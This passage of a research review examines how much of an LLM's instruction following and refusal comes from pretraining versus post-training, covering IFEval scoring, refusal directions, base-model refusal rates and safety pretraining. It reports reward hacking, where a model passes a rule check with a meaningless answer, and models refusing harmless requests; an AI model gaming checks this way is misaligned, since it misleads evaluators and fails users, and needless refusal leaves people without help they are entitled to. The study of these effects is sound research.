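Meaningless text can pass many of IFEval's checks, so a score of 26.6% doesn't show that the untrained model learned to follow a quarter of its instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, lists 25 types of rule. One forbids commas, another forbids certain words and a third requires lowercase letters. A short string of common lowercase words can satisfy all three, and it can also pass when a rule sets a maximum number of words or sentences. In one sample request, the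 model must say in fewer than 487 words who built the first artificial ice rink, and almost any short response meets that limit.

The 26.6% is also the best score after training, so the model could have learned a few habits from the 37,000 sample responses. A network that had learned to write short text with common words and occasional bullet points would pass more often than one that printed random tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't report which rules the model satisfied. The untrained model reached only 1.1% on GSM8K, where the answers are specific numbers that meaningless text seldom gets right.

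Strong models can also pass without answering the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IFBench, the similar test with different rules. When a request required exactly five numbers in the response, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Language models rated this response 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's response to the same request without the rule.

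RL on such rules can make the problem worse. In five model set-ups, Yoon and colleagues found that it raised the average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93 but lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models they compared, the version after RL obeyed more rules but gave worse answers than the version after DPO. A short program that raises an IFEval score may therefore make a model obey more rules without making its answers more useful. The number of bits measured with IFEval is specific to its scoring rule, so a test of useful answers could give a different number.

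### How much a model learns from its examples

Donoway and colleagues use a different measure, *excess description length* (EDL), which estimates how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on example $i$, they record its loss $\ell_i$ on that example. After all the training, they measure its average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$. The measure adds up the differences over all $n$ examples:

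$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose that two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end with 0.5. The first has losses of 2.0 and 0.9 on its first two examples and 0.5 on every example after that, so its EDL is 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 bits. The second stays at 2 bits for 1,000 examples before its loss drops to 0.5, so its EDL is 1,000 × 1.5 = 1,500 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, whereas the second had to learn it.

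A single example can be enough if it shows the model which of its abilities to use. After "What is 2 + 2?", a pretrained model might write "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and Donoway and colleagues count all three as possible correct responses. One example can show which kind of answer is wanted. If eight kinds were equally plausible, specifying one would take 3 bits of information.

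*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and instruction following. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. In controlled experiments, how much information a model needed depended on whether it already had relevant knowledge.

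*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, but closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, so a tiny addition can produce much of the improvement, while the rest requires perhaps a hundred times more. People who call post-training superficial may be looking at the first improvement, while those who disagree may be looking at the final score.

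The measure has two drawbacks for studying instruction following and refusal. Models usually learn the format of an answer first, which can look as if training has quickly unlocked an ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer. They also show that a rule contributes to the average only in proportion to how often it applies. If 5% of requests are harmful and learning to refuse lowers the loss on each by 2 bits, the average loss falls by only 0.1 bits. EDL on ordinary requests could therefore be small even when refusal changes a lot.

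### Random changes to pretrained weights

If an ability requires only a small addition, chance might sometimes supply it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a model:

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$$

Researchers added random noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to models' weights, then checked whether each changed model did better on a given task. Here $\epsilon$ is a list of normally distributed random numbers, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random changes that improved the score rose with model size.

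The improved models were specialists. Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, a change that helped with one task often hurt performance on another. Gan and Isola describe large pretrained models as surrounded by a thicket of such specialists. They used this finding to build a training method, RandOpt, which tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples and chooses each answer by a vote across the outputs of those 50 models. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard methods, including RL, although the RL-trained models were tested without a vote.

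RandOpt's scores stayed near zero on untrained networks of every size. Among pretrained models, it didn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and large gains began at around 1.5 billion. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. Random changes to the untrained network had almost no effect on the shape of its predictions. After the network was trained on many kinds of curve, random changes made it continue a line in many different ways, some correct.

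A very short program can specify the specialists. It can regenerate each random change from its seed, and picking one seed out of 5,000 takes about 12.3 bits. A list of 50 seeds therefore takes about 615 bits, plus the script. That information comes almost entirely from testing the candidates on the task, since the noise contains none.

This addition partly supplied the right format. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 86.7%. Problems the model had already solved but answered in the wrong format contributed 19.0 percentage points, and problems it had previously got wrong contributed 12.3. Most of the tested models had already been instruction-tuned. RandOpt also improved the Olmo 3 7B base model, but the tests measured performance on specific tasks, not whether RandOpt could turn a base model into an assistant.

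### The reply: random output biases and voting

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but questioned whether they come from specialists near the pretrained weights. They first made random changes to a single layer. On Countdown, a number puzzle, Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 66.6% unchanged and 90.8% with RandOpt, and changing any one layer recovered much of that gain.

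They then left all the weights alone and changed only the output. Each of their models adds a random number to the score of every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores}_i = \text{scores} + \sigma\epsilon_i$$

The list $\epsilon_i$ stays the same for every request and every position in the response. One version may slightly favour "so" and another "therefore", which can lead them to different solutions. Selection and voting work as before. The results for Olmo 3 7B Instruct on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were:

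| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Unchanged model, vote among sampled answers | 77.7% |
| Best 50 of 1,000 random weight changes, vote | 74.7% |
| Best 50 of 5,000 random weight changes, vote | 80.7% |
| Best 50 of 1,000 random output biases, vote | 81.3% |

With 5,000 candidates each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was significantly better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues also approximated how small weight changes would affect the token scores. Their approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which a weight change altered the model's top choice.

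A random output bias can't contain a skill such as solving equations. It resembles Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written adjustments to 15 tokens, except that its values are generated at random and then selected. The gains on strong models come largely from producing varied answers and voting among them. Voting helps only when the model already gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. On such problems, the model was close to showing the ability before anyone changed it.

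Voting alone works less well for weak models, whose answers are often wrong. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 34.3% at best with voting alone and 37.4% when voting was combined with random weight changes and selection. Selection can also favor versions of a model that rely on a shortcut. On a chemistry task, the selected versions of the same model gave the most common answer to 76% of the questions. They scored 24.9%, less than the 31.9% they would have scored by always giving that answer.

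Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the reply leaves open whether useful specialists exist near the pretrained weights. They tested language models with up to 7 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. The dispute matters less for the question of what pretraining contributes. A list of seeds adds very little information whether the seeds generate changes to the weights or biases on the output, so in both cases nearly all the information needed for the task was already in the model.

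### Potential and actual behaviour

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that a pretrained model already has the capacity for many tasks, and that a constant shift in its internal vectors puts that capacity to use. They take their terms from Aristotle, who distinguished having a capacity (potentiality) from using it (actuality).

They trained LoRA adapters for 18 models, most of them instruction-tuned, and measured how each adapter changed the internal vectors for different inputs. They split each change into two parts:

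$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \bar{\mathcal{F}} + \tilde{\mathcal{F}}(x)$$

An adapter's change splits into an average $\bar{\mathcal{F}}$, which is the same for every input $x$, and a remainder $\tilde{\mathcal{F}}(x)$, which depends on the input. The models kept 85% of the improvement on 17 question-answering and reasoning tasks when the adapters added only the average, and 61% when they added only the remainder. The average was therefore usually sufficient but not always necessary.

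They next trained a *shift adapter*, which adds one vector per layer to the model's internal vectors, using the same vector for every token. Average accuracy was 62.0% without adaptation, 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has about 40,000 numbers and LoRA has 9.2 million. At 16 bits each, that is roughly 640,000 bits compared with 147 million.

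Because the added vector is the same for every request, the frozen model must compute all the differences between its answers. Response tuning led to a similar conclusion for instruction following. Gröger and colleagues also tested nine behaviours, some close to ordinary instructions, such as answering in a given language, persona or format. The constant part alone kept 88% of the improvement on these instruction-like behaviours.

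But a constant vector can also store something new. Two of the nine behaviours required a letter cipher or a table of word pairs that the researchers had made up, so the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. The shift adapter learned them as well as LoRA did. Its 40,000 numbers can hold a small table, and the model can already use one. So the success of a small, constant addition doesn't prove that the model already had everything it needed. Gröger and colleagues suggest testing the adapter on inputs that were not in the training data. An adapter that makes a model answer new questions in French is using an ability the model already had, while one that works only for the word pairs it was trained on has memorised them.

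They also trained adapters for 15 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to find out when each capacity forms. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on three text classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, adapted models did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens.

The difference between elicitable and learnable abilities is clearest in a test with 42 writing systems, such as Thai script. At 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA, the larger of two adapters, could make the model write in at least 40 of them, but a shift adapter, which only applies a constant shift, worked for just 7 or 8. At 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. The early model could therefore learn the scripts, but a constant shift could elicit most of them only after further pretraining. Fine-tuning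 with LoRA alone would have shown almost no difference between the two checkpoints.

Gröger and colleagues explain the thickets by how precise a shift has to be. A trained shift kept at least half its effect when they rotated it by up to 50 degrees, so many shifts in similar directions also work. Random weight changes should produce a specialist more often when this range is wide. Consistent with this, random search found no specialists for the quarter of model and behaviour combinations with the narrowest range, and found some for 17% of the quarter with the widest. So although random changes often help with mathematics, they rarely make a model adopt a particular language, persona or format, even when the range is wide.

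### What a measure for refusal would need

None of these studies measured how many bits a base model needs to refuse harmful requests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier a released model makes a dangerous task. For refusal, the result would depend heavily on the scoring rule. If the test contained only harmful requests, a script of a few hundred bits that always prints "I can't help with that" would score 100% without any model. If half the requests were harmless and the right response to those was to help, the same script would score 50%.

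The response-tuning experiments give a rough idea of how much must be added. After training on 1,000 ordinary responses and 500 refusals, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of harmful requests and 32% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous. If every response that wasn't a refusal counted as help, it would score 78% on an equal mixture of the two kinds of request. At 100 tokens per response and 2 bits per token, the 1,500 responses would take about 300,000 bits, or less than 40 kilobytes. Llama-3.1-8B would score only 69% with about the same amount added, so the amount needed to reach a given score probably differs considerably between base models.

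## Whether base models refuse because their data contained chatbots

Some base models refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning. Many researchers had assumed they don't. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) stated in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". Either these models learn refusal from ordinary text, or their pretraining data already contains the refusals of earlier assistants. The second explanation would mostly fit the view that refusal comes from post-training, because the base model would be copying behaviour that post-training had created in another model.

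### Refusals without fine-tuning

Connor Kissane and colleagues tested the assumption in 2024. They gave 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench collection to three base models (Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion weights, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion) and to a chat version of each. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The team counted refusals by matching stock phrases at the start of each response, and checked responses by hand. The base models refused 48% of requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%.

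The base models already refused about half the requests. If models learned refusal only in fine-tuning, the base models should have refused almost none. Pretraining must therefore have made these refusals likely, and fine-tuning made them more frequent.

Newer base models refuse too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21 of 100 harmful requests and 1 of 100 harmless ones. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used harmful requests from another collection, BeaverTails. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%.

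### Where the refusals could come from

Chatbot transcripts are the most obvious source of base models' refusals. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users have posted many of its answers online, including refusals that open with "As an AI language model". A base model trained on later web pages could learn to write such a refusal when text labelled "Assistant" follows a harmful request. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 fit this explanation, because many of their refusals closely resembled those of a chat model.

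Developers also add assistant text on purpose. The Qwen team writes that it mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to filter the corpus and write part of it. It may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5, the version that Kissane and colleagues tested. The Qwen 1.5 base model worked with its official chat template unchanged, but the Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the request or printed nonsense when given Gemma's template, so Kissane and colleagues had to adapt it. A base model that handles a chat template without trouble has probably been trained on it. Olmo 3's midtraining data also includes assistant examples, so its base model's unsafe rate of 39.0% doesn't describe a model trained only on ordinary web text.

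Filtering pretraining data can raise the share of refusals in it without adding any. Google's Gemma 2 team filtered its pretraining data to reduce unsafe output. Suppose 1,000 passages contain a dangerous request, and 500 continue with instructions, 400 with something unrelated and 100 with a refusal. If a filter deletes 450 of the passages with instructions, the share of refusals rises from 10% to 18%. The share rises like this only if the filter keeps the passages with refusals. A cruder filter that deletes every page on a dangerous topic would leave the shares roughly as they were.

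Finally, people often refuse one another. Forum users write that they won't help with something illegal, and far more often that they're sorry but don't know the answer. Novels and film subtitles also contain refusals, a few of them by fictional computers. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL apologises to an astronaut and refuses to open a door. A text predictor can learn from all of these that a request may be followed by an apology.

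### Base models older than ChatGPT

Base models can refuse requests without having trained on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and all of LLaMA 1's web text is older than that, yet its base version refused about half of the 100 requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues also found refusals in the Llama-2-7B base model, whose pretraining text ends in September 2022.

LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were short and blunt, and in many of them the model wrote that it didn't understand the request or couldn't fulfil it. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals". Vicuna, the chat version in this comparison, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and it refused with long moral explanations. A forum user's "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how" begins with a phrase that the matching program counts as a refusal, although the user isn't objecting to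 anything. LLaMA 1 may have learned its refusals largely from replies like this.

Pythia-12B, whose training text dates from 2020 or earlier, refused less often. With a plain prompt that labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of harmful requests, and much of its other output was nonsense.

| Base model | Text from before ChatGPT | Harmful requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
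| Pythia-12B | Yes | JailbreakBench | 13% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Yes | JailbreakBench | About half |
| Mistral-7B | Not disclosed | BeaverTails | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | AdvBench | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | BeaverTails | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | BeaverTails | 48% |

The newer models don't refuse consistently more often than the older ones. The studies use different requests, prompts and phrase lists. Du and colleagues, for instance, also count responses that begin with "I don't", which would include "I don't know". The table therefore can't rule out a moderate effect of chatbot text, but a large effect should have produced a visible gap between LLaMA 1 and its successors. On this evidence, chatbot text changed the wording of base-model refusals more than their frequency.

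The results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia don't show whether the models refuse because a request is harmful or because of something else, such as its difficulty. Harmful requests are often for rare or difficult things, and a model that imitates human replies would say it doesn't know more often after a hard request than after an easy one. This could produce a gap like the one Du and colleagues found (21% versus 1%), because their harmless requests were everyday tasks from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama-2-7B base model that Hewitt and colleagues used also declined harmless requests. A fair control would use harmless requests that are as hard and as alarming as the harmful ones.

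### How much the prompt decides

Pythia-12B's rate rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt opened with a description of the conversation. The description, Vicuna's standard opening, introduces a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Unlike the URIAL prompt, it doesn't mention safety, harm or the option of refusing.

A base model predicts how a particular kind of text continues, and the prompt helps determine which kind. If $s$ stands for the kind of text, such as a helpdesk conversation, a forum thread or a list of questions, then

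$$p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{prompt})\, p(\text{refusal} \mid s, \text{request})$$

Suppose an assistant in a polite conversation would refuse a harmful request 60% of the time, and other kinds of text continue with a refusal 1% of the time. If the model assigns a 20% probability that a plain prompt is part of a polite conversation, it refuses about 13% of the time. If a description raises that probability to 95%, the model refuses 57% of the time, even though its weights and what it learned about harm haven't changed.

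Greedy decoding then exaggerates the difference. A model that gave refusals a probability of 13% after every request would never refuse if some other opening was always more likely, while one that gave them 57% would refuse every time. Pythia's rise to 100% could come from a much smaller change in probability. It also doesn't show that Pythia could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because in many of its refusals with the description the model again claimed to be unable to comply, and it may have refused any request.

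Kissane and colleagues left out Vicuna's description when they tested LLaMA 1, to keep the prompt from supplying the behaviour. Their 48% refusal rate is therefore not an upper limit, and they warn against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to the prompt can change them. A base model's refusal rate depends on how the request is presented, and even the word "Assistant" alone suggests a polite and somewhat cautious speaker.

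### Recognising harm, refusing and having a policy

Three abilities are easy to confuse. A model may recognise that a request is harmful, meaning that its internal activations differ from those for harmless requests. It may produce the words of a refusal. And it may apply a policy, declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones however the user phrases them. Pythia with the long description produced the words of a refusal, but its results give no evidence that it applied a policy. A model could also recognise that a request is harmful and still help.

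Arditi and colleagues tested whether base models recognize harmful requests, although they believed that these models never refuse. They had computed a refusal direction for each of 13 chat models, and adding it to a model's activations made the model decline even harmless requests, such as one for the physical benefits of yoga. They then ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through four chat models and their base versions, and measured how closely the last token's activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. The alignment was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones in the base models as well as the chat models. They conclude that the representation forms in pretraining and that fine-tuning repurposes it.

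The base models in this test received only the request and a line break, with no template or mention of an assistant. The signal therefore can't depend on the model predicting what an assistant would say, and more likely reflects the content of the request. How much it reflects harm rather than vocabulary is less certain, because the harmless requests again came from Alpaca and contain few alarming words.

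Du and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite result. They computed a separate refusal direction for each version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the base model's direction had very little similarity to those of the fine-tuned versions. When they added each direction to the activations on harmless requests, the refusal rates were:

| Model | No direction added | Own direction added | Base model's direction added |
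|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base model's direction produced refusals in the base model and the SFT version, but it had little effect on the Instruct versions. The Allen Institute trained the SFT version on Tülu 3 data, whereas Meta trained Instruct, so the SFT version is not an earlier stage of Instruct. The difference between 85% and 8% could therefore come from different data as easily as from a later training stage.

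The two results can both be right because Arditi and colleagues asked whether the chat model's direction separates the two kinds of request inside the base model, while Du and colleagues asked whether it is the main direction that separates them there. Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, and two unrelated directions among vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A similarity of 0.2 is well above that level, so two such directions would look very different on a chart but still overlap enough for a measurement along one to detect the signal along the other.

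Part of the low similarity in Llama may also come from the method. Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position for each model, which was the fourth from the end for the base model, the second from the end after SFT and the last for Instruct. Activations at different positions of a template differ for many reasons besides refusal. Token position can't explain the results for Gemma and Qwen, where both versions used the same layer and the last position, although their base templates weren't quite the same as the official ones. Post-training evidently changes how a model represents the decision to refuse far more than how it represents truth. A direction that separates true from false statements in the Llama base model worked about as well in the Instruct version as that version's own direction.

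The base model's direction may mostly represent harm, with post-training adding a representation of the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues for such a separation. An experiment by Kissane and colleagues also fits this reading. They added refusal directions to the activations of their base models, and the rate of refusal on harmful requests rose above 88%, whether the direction came from the base or the chat version. Base models can thus refuse when given this signal, even when they don't produce a strong enough signal themselves. With LLaMA 1, adding the base model's own direction often made it say that it was unable to comply, which suggests that the direction represented something closer to "can't" than to "won't".

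Yu and colleagues searched three base models for a small group of neurons that can produce refusals without the rest. They kept the weights fixed and used examples of refusals to learn which MLP neurons to leave active. The groups they found contain less than 1% of the neurons. With only these MLP neurons active, all three models refused every harmful request in BeaverTails, which they hadn't used in the search. The researchers take this as evidence that weak refusal circuits exist before any safety training.

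The learned selection of neurons can add information, as it did when researchers pruned random networks into image classifiers. Llama-3-8B has about a million neurons under Yu and colleagues' definition, and specifying 0.74% of them takes up to 66,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, which is enough to store a few stock refusals. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a network that refused everything would also score 100%. Separate searches in one model produced groups that overlapped by only 26%. The expected overlap for random groups of that size is 0.4%, but Yu and colleagues suspect that the shared neurons may serve basic language ability.

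Training provides better evidence for their claim. When they restricted safety training to the neurons they had found, the models gave fewer harmful responses and refused fewer harmless requests than after ordinary safety training. Training these neurons also worked better than training equally small random groups. The neurons were apparently well suited to refusal training, whether or not they formed a complete mechanism beforehand. Their role also changed as Llama-3-8B went through safety training, with the overlap between the groups found at neighbouring checkpoints falling from 98% to 78%.

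Base models most clearly lack a consistent policy on refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests as a base model, 99% after the Allen Institute's SFT, and 98% in Meta's Instruct version. All three versions refused at most 1% of harmless requests. Pretraining had given the model some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as suitable phrases for refusing. Two teams, each using its own data, then trained it to connect the two reliably. This agrees with the response-tuning results of An and colleagues.

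### Models trained on text from before 1931

Even LLaMA 1 and Pythia were trained on web pages full of helpdesks, forums and stories about computers. Text from before the computer contains none of these. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, offers the base model, an instruction-tuned version and the twin. In April 2026 the team was training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, for release that summer.

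Ready-made instruction data would have brought modern knowledge and manners into the model, so Levine and colleagues built their own in three steps:

1. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of poems and fables into requests with responses, and used these for SFT.
2. They wrote requests for tasks such as summarising a document, had talkie respond, and ran DPO on its own responses, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.
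3. They ran a second round of SFT on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

During the second step, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A base model can therefore learn to converse without any chatbot transcripts in its pretraining text. But a modern assistant chose which responses to reinforce and then graded the result, so a chatbot still influenced the rise. After this training, an earlier talkie with 7 billion weights wrote in lists, like a modern web article. *Chronologic* (2026) independently tested how well models represent the past. The instruction-tuned talkie did better than the other versions but struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, apparently because the instructions were too complex for it.

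The pretraining text also contains some modern writing, because some modern documents carry wrong dates and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The 7-billion-weight version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the larger one also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks matter less here than in studies of forecasting, since text about the 1940s contains no chatbot refusals, although the same dating errors could in principle admit a few recent pages.

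*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured the leaks by asking several historical models about events after their cutoffs (1,025 to 1,350 events per model). The instruction-tuned talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the later events and never gave both the right year and correct details. For events before its cutoff, it gave both in 34.5% of cases, compared with 2.9% for its base version. Most of this difference probably arose because tuning made the model answer questions about what it already knew, although the conversations with Claude could have added some facts.

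Luo and colleagues also trained a stricter model, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights, on text from 1700 to 1913. Modern models could write or select the requests in the tuning data, but every response had to consist of words from a historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". One version was tuned on 1,030 examples, the size of LIMA's dataset including its conversations. On 376 AlpacaEval requests that a person of the period could have answered, it won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on responses by modern language models. With so few requests, the difference from 50% could be chance. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many weights, so its data may still have been less effective.

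This extends Hewitt and colleagues' control with OLMo-7B. It is almost impossible for TypewriterLM's data to contain chatbot text even by accident, yet training on about a thousand examples still produced something like an assistant. It is hard to say how good that assistant is. On IFEval requests suited to the period, the instruction-tuned talkie scored 22.6% on one of the four measures, and the TypewriterLM version trained on 1,030 examples did significantly worse on all four. Even the untrained Olmo 3 network could reach scores in this range after some training, so such scores don't show that a model follows instructions.

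Neither team reports whether its model refuses harmful requests. A researcher could ask the base version of talkie and its modern twin about crimes that a reader in 1930 would understand, such as forging a cheque or poisoning a relative, and add harmless requests of similar difficulty. The instruction-tuned talkie would be the wrong version to test, because Claude may have preferred responses that declined harmful requests. Its first round of SFT could also have taught it to refuse, since letter-writing guides of the time usually include sample letters that decline an invitation or refuse a loan.

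The usual lists of refusal phrases would miss many of talkie's refusals. Someone in 1930 would be more likely to write "I must decline" or "I beg to be excused" than "I'm sorry, but I can't", and would never write "As an AI". The wording of the requests matters too. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a multiple-choice test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

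If talkie's base version refused about as often as its twin, then neither chatbot text nor the culture of online help would be necessary for refusal. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, because old books contain fewer conversations between strangers than the web does. Scanning errors also make talkie a weaker model, and a weak model produces more text that neither helps nor refuses. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

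A cleaner experiment would use only modern web text. FineWeb's pages come from dated crawls, so a researcher could train one base model on crawls from before November 2022 and another on the same amount of text from later crawls, then give both the same prompts. The two sets of pages would still differ in other ways, but much less than a 1925 newspaper differs from a forum.

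## Whether it matters at which stage safety data arrives

In ordinary training, the data and the stage change together. SFT gives Olmo 3 most of its refusal examples, but it also introduces the chat template and a loss computed only on the responses. If a model starts refusing after SFT, either the examples or the stage could be the reason. Comparing base models trained on web pages from before and after ChatGPT's release also wouldn't show whether refusal examples have to arrive in post-training.

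Researchers can separate the effect of safety data from the effect of when it arrives by training models on the same data in different orders. For example, one model could train on safety text and then on ordinary web pages, while another trains on the same texts in the opposite order. If only the content of the data matters, the two models should refuse equally often, so a difference would show that the order also matters.

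### Putting refusals into pretraining

Such experiments need safety data that fits into pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, made theirs from harmful web pages. They rated pages for harm from 0 to 5, using automatic classifiers, and then added four kinds of material:

- Rewritten pages, in which a Llama model with 8 billion weights explains the danger or the history behind the original. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation about racism between a parent and a child. The rewritten pages come to about 100 billion tokens.
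- Requests with refusals, based on pages rated 4 or 5. One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely declines and explains why. The team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles, such as student and teacher.
- Moral education, which turns these dialogues into articles.
- Warning tags, a special token placed at random points in harmful text, so that the model learns to predict the tag there.

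SafeLM has 1.7 billion weights. The full set of safety measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the model also refused some harmless requests. Dialogues in which an assistant declines a request are typically used in SFT, so safety data can evidently work in pretraining too. The comparison doesn't show whether it works better there, because both the data and its timing changed.

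### Starting early, late or never

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the same material was introduced. The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each, adding the safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only text rated safe. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout. All four then received the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. Finally, the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, because even harmless training can weaken refusal.

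The starting point that led to the fewest harmful responses depended on how the team generated text. They used either ordinary sampling, which picks among the ten most probable tokens, or SafeBeam, which relies on the warning tags. The table shows the best starting point for each method.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
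| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Under an automated attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the half in which the model gives the warning tag the highest probability. In training, each position in a harmful text had a 5% chance of receiving a tag. A model that classified harm perfectly would therefore give the tag a probability of about 5% in harmful text and almost 0% elsewhere. If a model's estimated probability that a passage was harmful were 40%, it would give the tag a probability of about 2%. SafeBeam ranks continuations by these small differences, and training with tags from the start gives a model more examples from which to learn to predict the tags.

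Ordinary sampling doesn't filter by the tag's probability, so the result depends on whether the model itself gives safe continuations higher probability. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that safety data is better at teaching this once a model has learned general language. Introducing safety data earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text using the model's activations. But the models with the clearest separation weren't the safest under ordinary sampling, so clearer separation didn't always make the output safer.

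The experiment doesn't fully isolate timing, because an earlier start also gives the model more safety data. A start at 0% gives it 600 billion tokens of the mixture that includes safety data, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't always produce a safer model, so the amount alone can't explain the results. But an intermediate proportion of safety data could be best, whenever it arrives. Training another model with the safety data from the last 240 billion tokens spread evenly over all 600 billion could test this. If that model were as safe as the one with the 60% start, the proportion would explain the latter's result without any effect of timing. The team also sampled responses five times but apparently didn't repeat the pretraining, so some differences between neighbouring starting points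 could be due to chance.

Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was less safe than those that received safety data partway through. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate one possible reason in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm, but kept descriptions of side effects. A small model trained on the remaining text still worked backwards from the harm to the drug for 30.6% of harmful requests in one attack test. Removing the side effects as well brought that rate close to zero, but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

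### The last 500 million tokens

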